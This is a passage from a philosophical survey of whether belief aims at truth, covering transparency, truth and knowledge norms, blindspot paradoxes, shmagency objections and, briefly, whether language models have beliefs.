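The explanation assumes that accepting a norm strongly affects what people do, and Steglich-Petersen objects that the effect would have to be implausibly strong. Wald develops the objection with an example. Your friend asks what you think of her new haircut, which you consider a huge mistake. You accept a norm against lying, but that does not stop you from considering other things, such as her feelings, and you may lie to spare them. It would not help to reply that the norm of truth always outweighs competing considerations. Even if you had just read Kant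 and decided that lying is never justified, you could still lie through weakness of will, whereas a person who knows that the world is round cannot give in to the million dollars in this way.

Shah and Velleman assume only that nobody can apply a norm to something in thought while trying to make it conform to a competing norm in practice. This is weaker than claiming that people always follow the norms they accept. Yet someone who lies about the haircut while thinking that she shouldn't seems to be a counterexample. The assumption may still hold for belief, but then we need to know what is special about belief, and the fact that a norm governs it doesn't explain that.

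Wald thinks the most promising answer is that the norm of truth "silences" other considerations, so that they are not reasons for belief at all. In an example he takes from Joseph Raz, a person can't choose to drink coffee because she loves Sophocles, since loving Sophocles is no reason to drink coffee. Perhaps a reward is equally unintelligible as a reason to believe that the earth is flat. Against this, Wald imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless you believe that the earth is flat. Most people would agree that you should try to acquire the belief by hypnosis or by reading flat-earth literature. If you could adopt it directly in response to the threat, it would be strange to call that irrational when the slower methods were reasonable.

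Wald concludes that Shah and Velleman reverse the explanation, because all that stops the demon's threat from being a reason for belief is that nobody can believe for such a reason. The threat's not being a reason therefore cannot explain why nobody can believe because of it. Someone might reply that the belief would be irrational by epistemic standards but rational by practical ones. Wald answers that a person who could believe on either basis would still need to know what to believe, and two separate verdicts would not settle that.

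If this is right, transparency needs an explanation that doesn't begin with norms. Wald suggests one that draws on Hieronymi, who identifies a person's belief that p with her answer to the question whether p. The demon's threat may make you wish you could answer yes, but you can't answer on the basis of the threat, because it doesn't bear on the question. Someone deliberating about what to believe is trying to form a belief, and only considerations that seem to her to bear on whether p can produce one. This is close to Steglich-Petersen's view, which also explains transparency by what someone is trying to do when she deliberates.

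### Whether a permission can settle the question

The normativist explanation has another difficulty, even if norms can motivate as strongly as it requires. Shah and Velleman say that correctness permits true beliefs without requiring them, with good reason, since nobody is obliged to hold every true belief about the number of blades of grass on London's lawns. But Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof argue that a permission cannot explain transparency. Suppose a woman concludes that her brother committed the burglary. The norm permits her to believe it, but also to have no belief on the matter. If the norm were all that guided her, she could still take into account that believing it would be painful and perhaps disloyal. Transparency is the claim that answering whether he did it also settles whether to believe it.

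Similarly, the handout points out that knowing a bishop move would be correct in chess doesn't settle whether to make it, because other moves may be correct too. The handout also suggests a reply for Shah and Velleman. Perhaps exactly one of believing p, disbelieving p and suspending judgement is correct at any time, and a person who considers the matter cannot avoid having one of these attitudes. In that case, the permitted attitude would in effect be required.

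Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof doubt that the options are so limited. Someone who receives a party invitation can say yes, no or maybe, but she can also fail to respond, which is different from saying maybe. They give a similar answer to the suggestion that people who deliberate are already committed to forming a belief one way or the other. If deliberation by its nature excludes everything except truth, then that explains transparency, and the norm isn't needed to explain it.

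Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof themselves propose that deliberation about belief looks only to the truth because people who deliberate endorse the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. They take this standard to imply nothing about what anyone ought to believe, much like the standards for a well-made spanner, and one of them traces it to the biological function of belief. This avoids the problem about permission, but it may be open to Wald's objection about weakness of will. A toolmaker who endorses the standards for spanners can still make a bad one to save money, so Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof would need to explain why nobody can deliberately fall short of the standard for belief.

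Kazemi (2022), in *Transparency and the truth norm of belief*, defends normativism by dividing transparency into two parts. The first is a shift between answers, in which settling whether p also settles whether to believe that p. Kazemi thinks this needs no explanation, because settling whether p just *is* believing or disbelieving that p. Once the woman has concluded that her brother did it, she already believes it, and it is too late to ask whether a permission would have been enough. The second is a shift between questions, from "should I believe this?" to "is it true?". These are different questions, and Kazemi argues that the norm explains why the first leads to the second. Whether the norm permits a true belief or requires it, the person has to find out whether p to know how the norm applies.

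Epistemic akrasia, or believing against one's own judgement, is a problem for the first half of this defence. Shah and Velleman describe a passenger who reasons her way to the conclusion that her plane is not going to crash, but finds that she still believes it will. They also cite T. M. Scanlon's case of someone who judges that Jones is an artful deceiver but still believes he can be relied on, because he seems so warm and friendly. If these descriptions are accurate, a person can answer the question whether p without believing her answer, so settling the question and believing cannot be quite the same. Kazemi could say that the passenger hasn't really settled the question, or that she has two conflicting beliefs, but either reply needs support beyond the fact that it saves the theory.

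Akrasia is less of a problem for transparency itself. The passenger considers only the evidence and doesn't treat her fear as a reason to think that the plane will crash. She reaches a conclusion but then fails to believe it, which Shah and Velleman count as a failure of rationality. They hold that the question whether to believe gives way first to the question whether to *judge*, which is a mental act that belief, a state, normally follows. Transparency therefore limits the grounds on which people can draw conclusions, but it doesn't guarantee that they will believe what they conclude.

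Guessing is again a problem for the second half of Kazemi's defence. Kazemi agrees that a guess, like a belief, is correct only if it is true, and that asking whether to guess does not immediately lead to asking whether p, since rewards and penalties matter too. So a standard of truth does not by itself produce the shift between questions. The normativist has to explain why belief's standard excludes rewards when the standard for guesses does not. Hieronymi's view makes the difference easier to understand. While the contestant regards the question as unanswered, she can guess "Lisbon" but can't believe that the answer is Lisbon. This seems to explain transparency better than any of the norms do, though a normativist could accept it and defend the truth norm on other grounds.

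### Which creatures transparency covers

Only a creature that can ask whether to believe something can find that this question gives way to the question of whether it is true. Shah and Velleman think that asking whether to believe something requires the concept of belief and much else, since nobody can distinguish belief from other attitudes without already having some beliefs about which methods lead to truth. A person's first beliefs therefore cannot come from deliberation about what to believe. Shah and Velleman call toddlers and animals unwitting believers because they have beliefs but cannot think of them as beliefs.

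Even when people do deliberate about what to believe, transparency leads them to ask what is true but doesn't ensure that they answer the question well. The man who grew up on propaganda may ask himself whether to believe a report, turn at once to whether it is true, and consult the newspaper that has misled him all his life. He has to regard his methods as good guides to the truth, even if they are not.

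A system can have a world model without being able to deliberate. A cleaning robot that maps a flat will change its map when it bumps into a chair, without deliberating about whether to believe that the chair is there. Transparency is a feature of deliberation about belief, so it cannot explain why the robot's map becomes more accurate.

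## The truth norm and the truths nobody can believe

Philosophers who explain belief's aim as a norm have found it difficult to say what the norm is. A truth norm is any principle that ties what one ought to believe, or may believe, to what is true. The obvious candidate is that one ought to believe something if and only if it is true. Taken literally, this requires people to believe things they cannot believe, and the weaker versions tend to be satisfied by a mind with no beliefs.

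Defenders of these principles have in mind an "ought" that applies to beliefs as such, whatever else the believer cares about. Raleigh, in *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, points out that it can't be the moral "ought", because a false belief is sometimes the morally best one to have. Nor can it mean what one ought to do *given* the aim of believing only truths, since that would make the norm trivial.

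The main candidates are as follows, where p is any proposition.

| Norm | If p is true | If p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Full norm: one ought to believe p if and only if p is true | One ought to believe p | One has no duty to believe p |
| Only-if norm: one ought to believe p only if p is true | Nothing follows | One has no duty to believe p |
| Consideration norm: if one considers p, one ought to believe it if and only if it is true | One ought to believe p if one considers it | One has no duty to believe p if one considers it |
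| Permission: one may believe p if and only if p is true | One may believe p | One ought not to believe p |
| Ban on falsehood: one ought not to believe p if and only if p is false | One may believe p | One ought not to believe p |
| Correctness standard: a belief that p is correct, or good, if and only if p is true | Believing p is correct | Believing p is incorrect |
| Knowledge norm: if one considers p, one ought to believe it if one would then know it, and otherwise one ought not to | It depends on whether one would know p | One ought not to believe p if one considers it |

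### More truths than anyone can believe

Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi set out the best-known objections to the full norm in 2007 and returned to them in 2013. Whiting explains in *Should I Believe the Truth?* that they divide the norm into two claims, that one ought to believe p if it is true and that one ought to believe p only if it is true.

Some philosophers reject the claim that one ought to believe whatever is true, because there are infinitely many truths and some are too complex for anyone to grasp. Whiting (2013), in *Truth*, gives the example of a single truth that states the dimensions and mass of every grain of sand on every beach in Cornwall. According to the widely accepted principle that "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so nobody ought to believe the truth about the sand.

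Shackel (2014), in *The Nought Belief Paradox*, mentions the possible defence that the full norm describes an ideal believer, who would believe every truth, while the limits of human minds restrict which truths it covers for us. But then the norm for human beings is narrower, and someone still has to state it.

Paul Boghossian kept only the other claim, that one ought to believe p only if it is true. This only-if norm requires nothing impossible, but Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that it requires nothing at all. If p is true, nothing follows about what anyone should believe. If p is false, it follows only that one has no duty to believe p, not that one has a duty *not* to believe it. Suppose the rule is that guests ought to bring a present only if it is a birthday party. A guest who brings a present to an ordinary party hasn't broken the rule. Similarly, someone with thousands of false beliefs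 complies with the only-if norm, as does a mind with no beliefs. The norm's defenders presumably want it to forbid false beliefs and can reword it to do so, but even then it never requires anyone to believe anything.

Ralph Wedgwood's consideration norm limits the duty to believe truths to propositions that a person considers. Nobody can consider the truth about the sand, so the norm gives nobody a duty to believe it.

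### A truth that belief makes false

Bykvist and Hattiangadi argue that the consideration norm fails too, because of what Roy Sorensen called blindspots. In their use of the term, a blindspot is a proposition that can be true but that nobody can truly believe. Their example is "it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining". Suppose that an island has one inhabitant, a lighthouse keeper, who is indoors and considering whether this proposition is true of her island. There are three cases:

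- It is raining, and she does not believe that it is. The proposition is true, so she ought to believe it.
- It is raining, and she comes to believe the whole proposition. She now believes, among other things, that it is raining, so it is no longer the case that nobody believes this. The proposition has become false, and her duty to believe it has gone.
- It is not raining. The proposition is false whatever she believes, and she has no duty to believe it.

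The keeper may be able to believe the proposition if she is confused enough, but she can't believe it while she ought to. Paying a debt also ends the duty to repay it, but it does so by satisfying the duty, whereas the keeper's duty ends because acting on it has left her with a false belief. Bykvist and Hattiangadi therefore rely on a slightly stronger principle than "ought implies can": if one ought to do something, it must be possible to do it while one still ought to. Swindlehurst, in *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*, calls this "'ought' implies 'can satisfy'".

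One response is to limit the norm to propositions that a person can truly believe. Bykvist and Hattiangadi reply that the norm would then have no bearing on blindspots, although the right response to a blindspot is surely not to believe it. They also point out that the two halves of the blindspot are not blindspots themselves. The keeper could truly believe that it is raining, and she could truly believe that nobody believes it is raining, as long as she doesn't believe that it is raining. When both halves are true, the limited norm therefore implies that she ought to believe each of them. If a duty to believe each half implies a duty to believe both together, she ought to believe the blindspot after all.

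Podlaskowski (2010), in *Unbelievable Thoughts and Doxastic Oughts*, replies that such duties add up only when the combination could be true while the person believes it. This removes the duty to believe the blindspot, but the keeper still has two duties that she can't fulfil together, since believing that it is raining makes it false that nobody believes it. Podlaskowski suggests that each duty may hold only other things being equal, so that the need for consistency can override one of them. That is plausible, but then the truth of a proposition she is considering no longer settles whether she ought to believe it.

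In *Should You Believe the Truth?*, Carr argues that the problem extends far beyond odd sentences about rain and would affect even a believer with unlimited powers. Suppose you ought to believe all and only truths. You are not omniscient, so there is some truth you don't believe, such as that there is a spare key under the mat. It is also true that you don't believe this. So you ought to believe both that the key is there and that you don't believe it is there, but if you held both beliefs, the second would be false.

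Carr then tries reading the norm as a requirement to believe what you *would* believe if you were omniscient. You would then know how to cure cancer and whether you were going to tell anyone. So you ought now to believe either that you will spread the cure or that you are letting people die by keeping it secret, and presumably neither is true. Carr concludes that there is no objective norm of belief. The argument is most damaging to philosophers who want the truth norm to describe an ideal set of beliefs, which real people's beliefs resemble more or less closely. A norm that assesses beliefs one at a time doesn't need such an ideal. Carr considers this reply and objects that such a norm couldn't be used to assess whole sets of beliefs, but not every defender of a truth norm wants to use it for that.

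### Permission instead of duty

Whiting thinks Bykvist and Hattiangadi wrongly assume that a correct belief is one that a person ought to have. Like Shah and Velleman, he takes correctness to permit true beliefs without requiring them, and he proposes that one may believe p if and only if p is true. This forbids false beliefs, because one ought not to believe what one is not permitted to believe. Truths that are too complex to believe are not a problem for this norm, because being permitted to do something only means having no duty not to do it, and nobody has a duty not to believe the truth about the sand.

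Whiting compares beliefs to maps. A London Underground map that put Waterloo on the Victoria line would be bad, but nobody thinks the real map is bad for leaving out Chicago. A driving instructor in Britain ought to believe that people there drive on the left, but because of her job, not simply because it is true.

Raleigh's ban on falsehood is equivalent to Whiting's permission. The keeper can comply with both by not believing the blindspot, so neither gives her a duty she can't satisfy. Oddly, though, she is permitted to believe the blindspot while it is true and she doesn't believe it, but forbidden to as soon as she does. Whiting first considered limiting the permission to propositions that one can truly believe, but later thought this looked ad hoc. He replied instead that if a proposition is true at a certain time, one may believe it at *that* time. The keeper doesn't believe the blindspot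 at any time when it is true, so she never believes it with permission and then loses that permission.

Raleigh defends the shift from permitted to forbidden. Someone might come to believe that it is raining just as the rain stops. Her belief is then forbidden, though it would have been permitted an instant earlier, and nobody thinks this is a defect in the norm. The keeper's own belief changes the facts, but whether that belief is permitted still depends only on the facts. She can also work out in advance that believing the blindspot would make it false, so the norm still gives her some guidance.

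The shift would disappear if the norm forbade believing whatever *would be* false if one believed it. Raleigh thinks this has an unwelcome result for propositions that belief makes true, such as "there is no greatest prime number and somebody believes that there is no greatest prime number". This proposition is false until somebody believes that there is no greatest prime, but the revised norm would permit a person to grow more and more confident of it while it was still false.

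Wei (2019), in *The Permissible Norm of Truth and "Ought Implies Can"*, argues that the permission also conflicts with "ought implies can". The permission entails a duty not to believe falsehoods, but there may be falsehoods that some people can't help believing. People with Capgras delusion, for example, can't stop believing that an impostor has replaced a close relative. The ancient Greeks' best evidence supported their false belief that the morning star and the evening star were different bodies. If we were all brains in vats, we still couldn't live normally without believing that we weren't.

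Whiting had discussed a similar case, in which a man is psychologically unable to give up his belief in aliens. He replied that such an inability doesn't cancel a duty, since Scrooge ought to pay his staff more even if he is psychologically unable to. He also doubted whether an attitude a person could never give up, whatever the evidence, would really be a belief. Wei objects that Whiting's doubt relies on the kind of account of belief that critics of the truth norm reject.

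Wei's Greek example is the weakest, because good evidence for a falsehood can make believing it reasonable without making it impossible to suspend judgement. The delusion is a better example. Even so, the permission is easier to defend than the full norm. There are certainly infinitely many truths that nobody can believe, whereas falsehoods that people cannot help believing are probably rare, and a defender could exempt them.

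### The mind that believes nothing

Someone with no beliefs complies perfectly with both the permission and the ban on falsehood. Carr argues from this that these norms lead to scepticism. If avoiding false beliefs is all that matters, suspending judgement about everything is certain to succeed, while forming a belief always carries some risk of error, however good the evidence. Someone who wants to comply should therefore believe nothing.

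Raleigh compares the ban with the commandment not to covet one's neighbour's ox. Stones can't break this commandment because they have no desires, but it still constrains people, who do. He thinks that someone who draws no conclusion from overwhelming evidence of rain may be making a practical mistake but isn't making a theoretical one. Someone who *deliberately* withholds belief despite excellent evidence does break the ban, in his view, because she has a false belief about what the evidence supports. But she need not be wrong about the evidence. She may agree that it makes rain 99 per cent likely and deny only that this is enough for belief. If avoiding falsehood is all that matters, it is hard to say why she is mistaken.

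Whiting accepts that evidence alone never requires a person to believe anything. If I have evidence that the cakes are burning, I also have evidence that either the cakes are burning or Tolstoy wrote *Great Expectations*, but nobody would criticise me for not believing this or endless other propositions like it. When people do have reason to form a view, it comes from something other than the evidence. A teacher may have reason to form a view of her pupil's ability, and then she ought to believe what the evidence shows. On this account, a navigator who has no beliefs about the rocks has not broken any norm of belief.

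Conor McHugh objects that this doesn't fit our ordinary judgements, because we expect anyone with an attitude to a question to believe what compelling evidence supports. He discusses a norm that restores the duty to believe truths, but only for propositions towards which a person has some attitude, whether belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. This norm covers cases that the consideration norm misses. A tenant who has had three eviction notices might avoid considering whether he will lose his flat, but if he orders new carpets, he apparently believes that he will keep it. A person can also no longer comply by suspending judgement about everything, because suspending judgement about a truth breaks this norm.

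Blindspots are still a problem, since the keeper may have suspended judgement about one that is true. A defender of the norm could accept that the keeper then has a duty she can't satisfy but argue that this does no harm. If she believes the blindspot, her belief is certain to be false, whereas if she doesn't believe it, she complies as long as it is false. Anyone trying to comply would therefore never believe a blindspot. This reply is reasonable but requires rejecting the principle that "ought" implies "can satisfy". Whiting separately objects to limiting duties to propositions that someone has an attitude towards, arguing that if evidence by itself gives no reason to believe a proposition, merely having an attitude towards it can't create one.

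### Correctness and knowledge as alternatives

Wei mentions that one could avoid the conflict with "ought implies can" by treating truth as a standard of value. It would be good or ideal to have true beliefs, even if nobody could have all of them. Such a standard imposes no duties, so truths too complex to believe pose no problem for it. Blindspots pose no problem either, because if the keeper believes one, her belief is false and therefore incorrect, and if she doesn't, there is no belief to assess.

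The disadvantage is that such a standard may not be much of a norm. McHugh and Whiting, in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, report the objection that calling true beliefs correct only sorts beliefs into two groups and prescribes nothing. They suggest the reply that if true belief is good, people may have reasons to seek it. The problem of too many truths then returns in a milder form, because people would seem to have some reason to find out how many blades of grass are on every lawn. This is easier to accept than a duty to find out, since a reason can be so weak that it hardly ever matters.

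Other philosophers replace truth with knowledge. Shackel quotes Timothy Williamson's claim that "belief aims at knowledge", and observes that it is hard to see what could be wrong with a belief that the person knows to be true. But a belief that is true by luck does seem to have something wrong with it. This need not conflict with Velleman's view that such a belief is still correct, since he may be assessing the belief itself, while these philosophers are assessing how the person formed it.

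The simplest knowledge norm is that one ought to believe p if and only if one knows p. Swindlehurst rejects it because knowing something already involves believing it, so nobody could violate a duty to believe what they know. He prefers a norm based on what a person is in a position to know, meaning what she would know if she believed it. If the keeper believed the blindspot, it would be false, so she wouldn't know it. She therefore ought not to believe it, whether or not she already does. None of the truth norms in the table gives such a simple result.

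Swindlehurst's main worry about this norm is that a person may be in a position to know p when p entails some q that is too complex for her to grasp. If she were in a position to know everything that follows from p, she would be in a position to know q, which seems wrong. He responds by denying that she is in a position to know everything that follows from p, and draws on an example from Sven Rosenkranz. Just before a storm, someone alone with a bougainvillea in full view may be in a position to know that it has exactly seven blossoms. She knows she will never bother to find out, so she may also be in a position to know that nobody will ever know this. But she can't be in a position to know both things together. The example is persuasive, though accepting it requires an unusual logic for "being in a position to know". The norm may not need this defence, since it applies only to propositions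 that a person considers, and the person in the first case can't consider q.

Shackel's own paradox, about the proposition "this proposition ought not to be believed", threatens both truth norms and knowledge norms. Shackel applies it to the full norm, but it works at least as well against the permission. If the proposition is true, one may believe it, although it states that one ought not to. If it is false, one ought not to believe it, and since that is what it states, it is true. The result is weaker for the knowledge norm, because the contradiction depends on assuming that someone knows the norm, so at most it follows that nobody can know the norm. The paradox resembles the ancient one about the sentence "this sentence is false", which few people take as a reason to give up the notion of truth. It may be a problem about self-reference in general more than about belief.

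### Truth norms and norms of evidence

A traveller reads on the departures board that her train leaves from platform 4. The board is nearly always right, but today the train leaves from platform 9. According to the permission, she ought not to believe that it leaves from platform 4. Yet she has done nothing unreasonable, and it would be strange for her to believe that it leaves from platform 9. The man beside her believes that it leaves from platform 9 because nine is his lucky number. His belief is true, but he has no good reason for it.

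Raleigh deals with such cases by distinguishing objective norms from subjective ones. A truth norm is objective because whether a person complies with it depends on the facts, including facts she cannot know. A norm of evidence, such as the rule that one ought not to believe something without adequate evidence, is subjective because compliance depends on the information she has. Raleigh follows John Pollock in using the objective norm to evaluate the belief and the subjective norm to evaluate the believer. There is therefore no contradiction in saying that the traveller's belief is wrong but that she was right to form it.

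Many philosophers think that norms of evidence are instructions for complying with the truth norm. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that the truth norm itself cannot guide anyone. To find out whether I may believe that it is raining, I have to find out whether it is raining, and by then I already have a belief about it. McHugh and Whiting describe one common reply, that the truth norm guides people indirectly, through a rule such as believing only what the evidence supports.

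Not every truth norm supports a sensible rule about evidence, though. Suppose a coin has landed and nobody has looked at it. The consideration norm requires someone who considers the matter to believe that it landed heads if it did and tails if it did not. The only reasonable thing for her to do is suspend judgement, but then she is certain to break the norm. The permission does better here, because it allows her to suspend judgement about the coin. But by Carr's sceptical argument, she would also do best to suspend judgement about the platform, however reliable the board. A sensible norm of evidence balances the chance of gaining a true belief against the risk of a false one, and neither the consideration norm nor the permission settles how to do that.

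Belief also differs from guessing in how much evidence it requires. Raleigh proposes that one may guess an option as long as no other option has better evidence. So one may guess that the coin landed heads, but not believe it. Following the evidence is a good way for the traveller to get true beliefs only because departures boards are usually right, which no norm of belief can ensure.

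## What a constitutive aim can and cannot explain

Suppose that belief does aim at truth, in some sense that survives these objections. It is tempting to conclude something about how accurate minds are:

1. Belief aims at truth.
2. This system has beliefs.
3. So this system's beliefs are mostly true.

The conclusion doesn't follow, for reasons that depend on what the first premise means. If it means that a norm of truth applies to every belief, it is a claim about how to assess beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such a norm can be in force, leaving false beliefs open to criticism as incorrect, even if nobody satisfies it. Similarly, a street can have a speed limit of 30 even if every driver does 40. The norm could therefore apply to all of a system's beliefs even if every one of them were false.

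If the premise means that evidence regulates beliefs, it concerns their causes, but it may require very little of those causes. Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, describes two ways a woman called Molly might come to believe that her husband has coughed in his sleep for twenty nights in a row. In the first, she counts the nights she remembers hearing him, but one of those memories comes from a dream. In the second, she hears him tonight and finds it irritating. She remembers little about the earlier nights, but she has read that a cough lasting more than nineteen nights calls for a doctor, and she wrongly thinks that seeing a doctor would stop the coughing at once. Evidence has some influence even in the second case, because she does hear him tonight. A definition that requires only some influence therefore counts both states as beliefs, though a mind full of beliefs like the second would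 be wrong about many things.

One could define belief more strictly, so that a state is a belief only if evidence mostly controls it. That makes the conclusion more plausible but the second premise harder to establish. To find out whether a system has beliefs, we would first have to find out how well its states follow the evidence, which is the work the argument was meant to save us. Similarly, a school could ensure that all its pupils pass their exams by not counting anyone who fails as a pupil, but this wouldn't help a parent who wanted to know whether her daughter would pass.

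### Why have beliefs and not something similar?

David Enoch raised a related problem in ethics. Constitutivists, including Christine Korsgaard, try to derive what people ought to do from what it is to be an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines someone who accepts their analysis of agency but is unmoved by it. If being an agent requires having a certain aim, this person is happy to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim, and he loses only the right to be called an agent.

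Flowerree, in *Epistemic Schmagency?*, applies the objection to belief. A good knife is sharp, but someone who uses a knife only for butter has no reason to sharpen it. Flowerree argues that if truth is the standard for beliefs in the way sharpness is for knives, that standard doesn't give anyone a reason to have true beliefs. Her example is Alex, who reads psychological research finding that people with optimism bias, the tendency to rate oneself and one's prospects too highly, are happier and more successful. Alex decides to cultivate the bias. If someone objects that her new attitudes will be bad beliefs, she can reply that she would rather be a "schmeliever", whose attitudes follow a norm of optimism. Flowerree finds this reply intelligible and even plausibly rational. She also cites Hazlett, who argued in 2013 that people in fact shouldn't be good believers.

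If a robot's map of a building must aim at truth to count as a belief, an engineer could give the robot the same map without that aim. The robot would then have no beliefs about the building, but it would find the stairs just as easily.

Constitutivists usually reply that some activities, unlike chess, are inescapable. Nobody can decide what to do without already being an agent, and agents need beliefs. As Railton has argued, someone who replaced all her beliefs with wishes could form no intentions. You can't intend to catch the nine o'clock bus, for example, without some beliefs about buses. When Alex asks whether to be a believer, she relies on her belief that optimists are happier. Velleman thinks that a request for reasons makes sense only relative to some standard, so it makes no sense to ask why one should be an agent while rejecting every standard for answering.

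To defend an aim at truth, this reply would have to show that agents need *belief*, including its aim, and not just some state that represents the world and guides action. The bus example doesn't show this, since a state like the robot's map might be enough. The reply would also have to show that people have reason to meet a standard they can't escape. Flowerree describes Sam, whose paranoia makes him think the postal service is spying on him. A more paranoid thought is a better example of a paranoid thought, but Sam has no reason to become good at having such thoughts, even if he can never get rid of them.

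Flowerree answers that the norms of belief come from agency. An agent has to represent how things are before she can try to change them, and keep that representation up to date as she acts. What she takes to be true is also part of her action, much as paint is part of a painting. So she should be a believer because she is an agent and agency requires it. Other philosophers think that Enoch's objection was never very strong. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

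These answers may support the claim that agents ought to have true beliefs, but we still can't infer that their beliefs are accurate, because agents often fail to do what they ought. Alex needs accurate beliefs about doors and buses to get through the day, but she can have all of those and still greatly overrate her chances of becoming a film star.

### Denying that belief has a norm of its own

So far we have assumed that belief has a constitutive aim or norm, but several philosophers deny this. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, accepts that people often ought to have true beliefs. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, and Papineau has a personal reason to know when Tottenham Hotspur are playing. But he thinks all such reasons are moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic, and that the nature of belief adds no further kind. On his view, if none of these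 reasons applies, there is nothing wrong with a false belief. His example is John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family but feels well, is confident that he doesn't have it, and so never takes the test that would distress him. We would call John's belief unjustified, but Papineau thinks it doesn't follow that John ought not to hold it. Similarly, a chess move may be the best one available, but it doesn't follow that you ought to make it if you don't care about winning and your opponent would be badly upset by losing.

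Papineau also asks how a special norm of belief would compete with other considerations. If John's risk of error is a reason to take the test, we should be able to ask how bad the error would be compared with the distress. But once we set aside all the moral and personal harm of being wrong, it is hard to see how one error could be worse than another.

Normativists object that Papineau takes beliefs for granted when he asks when true ones are valuable. They think there would be no beliefs without the norm. In reply, Papineau imagines a community of schmelievers who, unlike Alex, have no preference for optimism. They have states that track the truth, arise from perception and guide action just as beliefs do, but their society doesn't require these states to be true in general, and nobody is sensitive to any such requirement. Even if only people who are sensitive to such a requirement count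 as having beliefs, Papineau sees nothing wrong with being a schmeliever when there is no other reason for the truth to matter.

The schmelievers might be careless about the kings of ancient Assyria, but they would presumably see a cliff edge as clearly as we do, since their eyes work the same way. If so, a norm of truth explains very little of why our beliefs about cliffs are accurate.

Glüer and Wikforss also do without a norm. They suggest in *Aiming at Truth* that belief's role in action and its sensitivity to evidence are enough to distinguish it. If so, evidence must have some effect on what people believe. A definition that mentioned only the role in action would imply nothing about accuracy, because people act on their beliefs even when they are wrong about where everything is.

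Glüer and Wikforss object that the truth norm can't guide anyone. If they are right, the norm can't make anyone's beliefs more accurate. Papineau rejects the norm but accepts the usual reply that it can guide people indirectly, through rules such as believing something only if their informants are experts. How much this helps depends on the rules. Doctors disagree about whether to suspend judgement on treatments that nobody has tested in randomised trials. Both sides can accept that they ought to believe only what is true, but that doesn't settle which side will end up with more accurate beliefs.

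Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, turn the objection about weakness of will into a dilemma for the claim that a truth norm best explains transparency. The explanation works if accepting a norm always motivates people to follow it, which is implausible. If accepting the norm only sometimes motivates them, the norm explains at most a general tendency to consider the truth. A disposition to respond mostly to evidence would explain that tendency just as well, without any norm.

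Pascal Engel, a normativist, accepts that people can consider the norm of truth and fail to follow it, which puts him on the second horn. A normativist who wanted to stay on the first could deny that anyone can knowingly believe what she judges incorrect. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue for something like this because, they say, our beliefs give us our sense of what the facts are. Cowie and Greenberg reply that Hume judged he had no reason for his beliefs about the external world but couldn't help having them. But Hume didn't judge those beliefs false, so his case isn't quite a counterexample. The passenger who concludes that her plane is safe but still believes it will crash is a better one. If her case is possible, even someone who accepts the norm and reasons well may end up with a false belief.

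In *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?*, Fileva argues that people are too quick to infer an aim from the way evidence limits what we can believe. Biases limit it too. During a war, for example, people may be unable to conclude that the enemy is no guiltier than their own country, even if the evidence supports this. Yet nobody infers that beliefs aim to agree with our biases. A normativist can answer that we criticise people for letting bias influence their beliefs but not for letting evidence do so, and that the truth norm explains the difference. That is a fair answer about which influences are legitimate, but it doesn't show which is stronger.

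### Delusions, religious convictions and text predictors

Schnurr describes a person called Rex, who hallucinates a dinosaur in the room. Rex hallucinated injuring it the day before, and so believes today that it has dried blood on its skin. The inference from injury to dried blood is reasonable, but almost everything else has gone wrong. Glüer and Wikforss think there must be some limit to how irrational a state can be and still count as a belief. A normativist who thinks the truth norm must guide belief formation might say Rex's state is beyond that limit.

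Schnurr objects that the norm would then not apply to the state at all, a problem she calls "lawless deviance". In another of her examples, Mariah and Betty both wrongly think that a man, Tom, is lying. Mariah, a former detective, thinks so mainly because Tom sweats and looks about shiftily, though she is also prejudiced against his ethnic group. Betty thinks so mainly because of her prejudice. If the threshold for belief falls between the two, only Mariah's attitude counts as a belief, so only hers breaks the norm of belief, even though Betty's is more prejudiced.

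Normativists could answer that other norms apply to states like Betty's, but they would then have to say what those norms are. It is simpler to drop the requirement of guidance and say that the truth norm applies to Rex and Betty whether or not it influences them. This deals with lawless deviance, but it also means that the norm need not affect what people believe, and Rex's fear of the dinosaur is the same on either answer.

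People who all aim at truth can still reach incompatible religious convictions. Fileva mentions G. A. Cohen's point that many of our most important religious and political beliefs are an accident of birth. Suppose two sisters, separated as babies, grow up in religions that contradict each other. Each sincerely wants to know the truth and accepts that it would be a mistake to believe in a false religion. At least one of them is wrong about matters that shape her whole life. The aim can't explain why one sister's beliefs are more accurate than the other's, because both sisters have it.

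Someone might reply that such convictions aren't really beliefs. Fileva considers a test for belief based on surprise. If I believe there is popcorn on the table and find none, I will be astonished, but a gravely ill person who has told herself she will recover may not be astonished to learn that she is dying. A farmer who says God will send rain may not be astonished by a drought either. But Fileva thinks people can succeed in convincing themselves, and then they do have the belief. This seems true of many religious people. Even if the test excluded some of them, they would go on praying and fasting as before, so we would learn nothing new about how accurate their picture of the world is by reclassifying their convictions.

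Suppose a language model accurately represents a medieval physician's false theory that black bile causes melancholy, and uses it to predict his writings. *Are language models rational?* sets out an easy argument that models have beliefs: they can say that Paris is the capital of France, so they know it, and knowledge is a kind of belief. A similar argument might suggest that this model falsely believes that black bile causes melancholy. But perhaps it has only a true belief about what the physician would write, or perhaps it has no belief on the matter and represents his theory as a novelist might, in a state that has no standard of truth. These descriptions disagree about whether the model has made a mistake, but it might produce the same words whichever is correct.

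*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* makes accuracy one of the conditions for attributing beliefs to a model. The condition applies only to questions whose answers researchers know and on which they expect the model to have true beliefs, given its training data. We interpret a speaker of an unfamiliar language in a similar way, by assuming that she is right about ordinary things such as whether it is raining. Requiring accuracy is a sensible way to look for beliefs, but if a model passes, the accuracy of its beliefs on those questions isn't a further discovery, because passing required it. The paper allows that training could conceivably produce beliefs that are not at all accurate.

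### Which accounts predict accuracy

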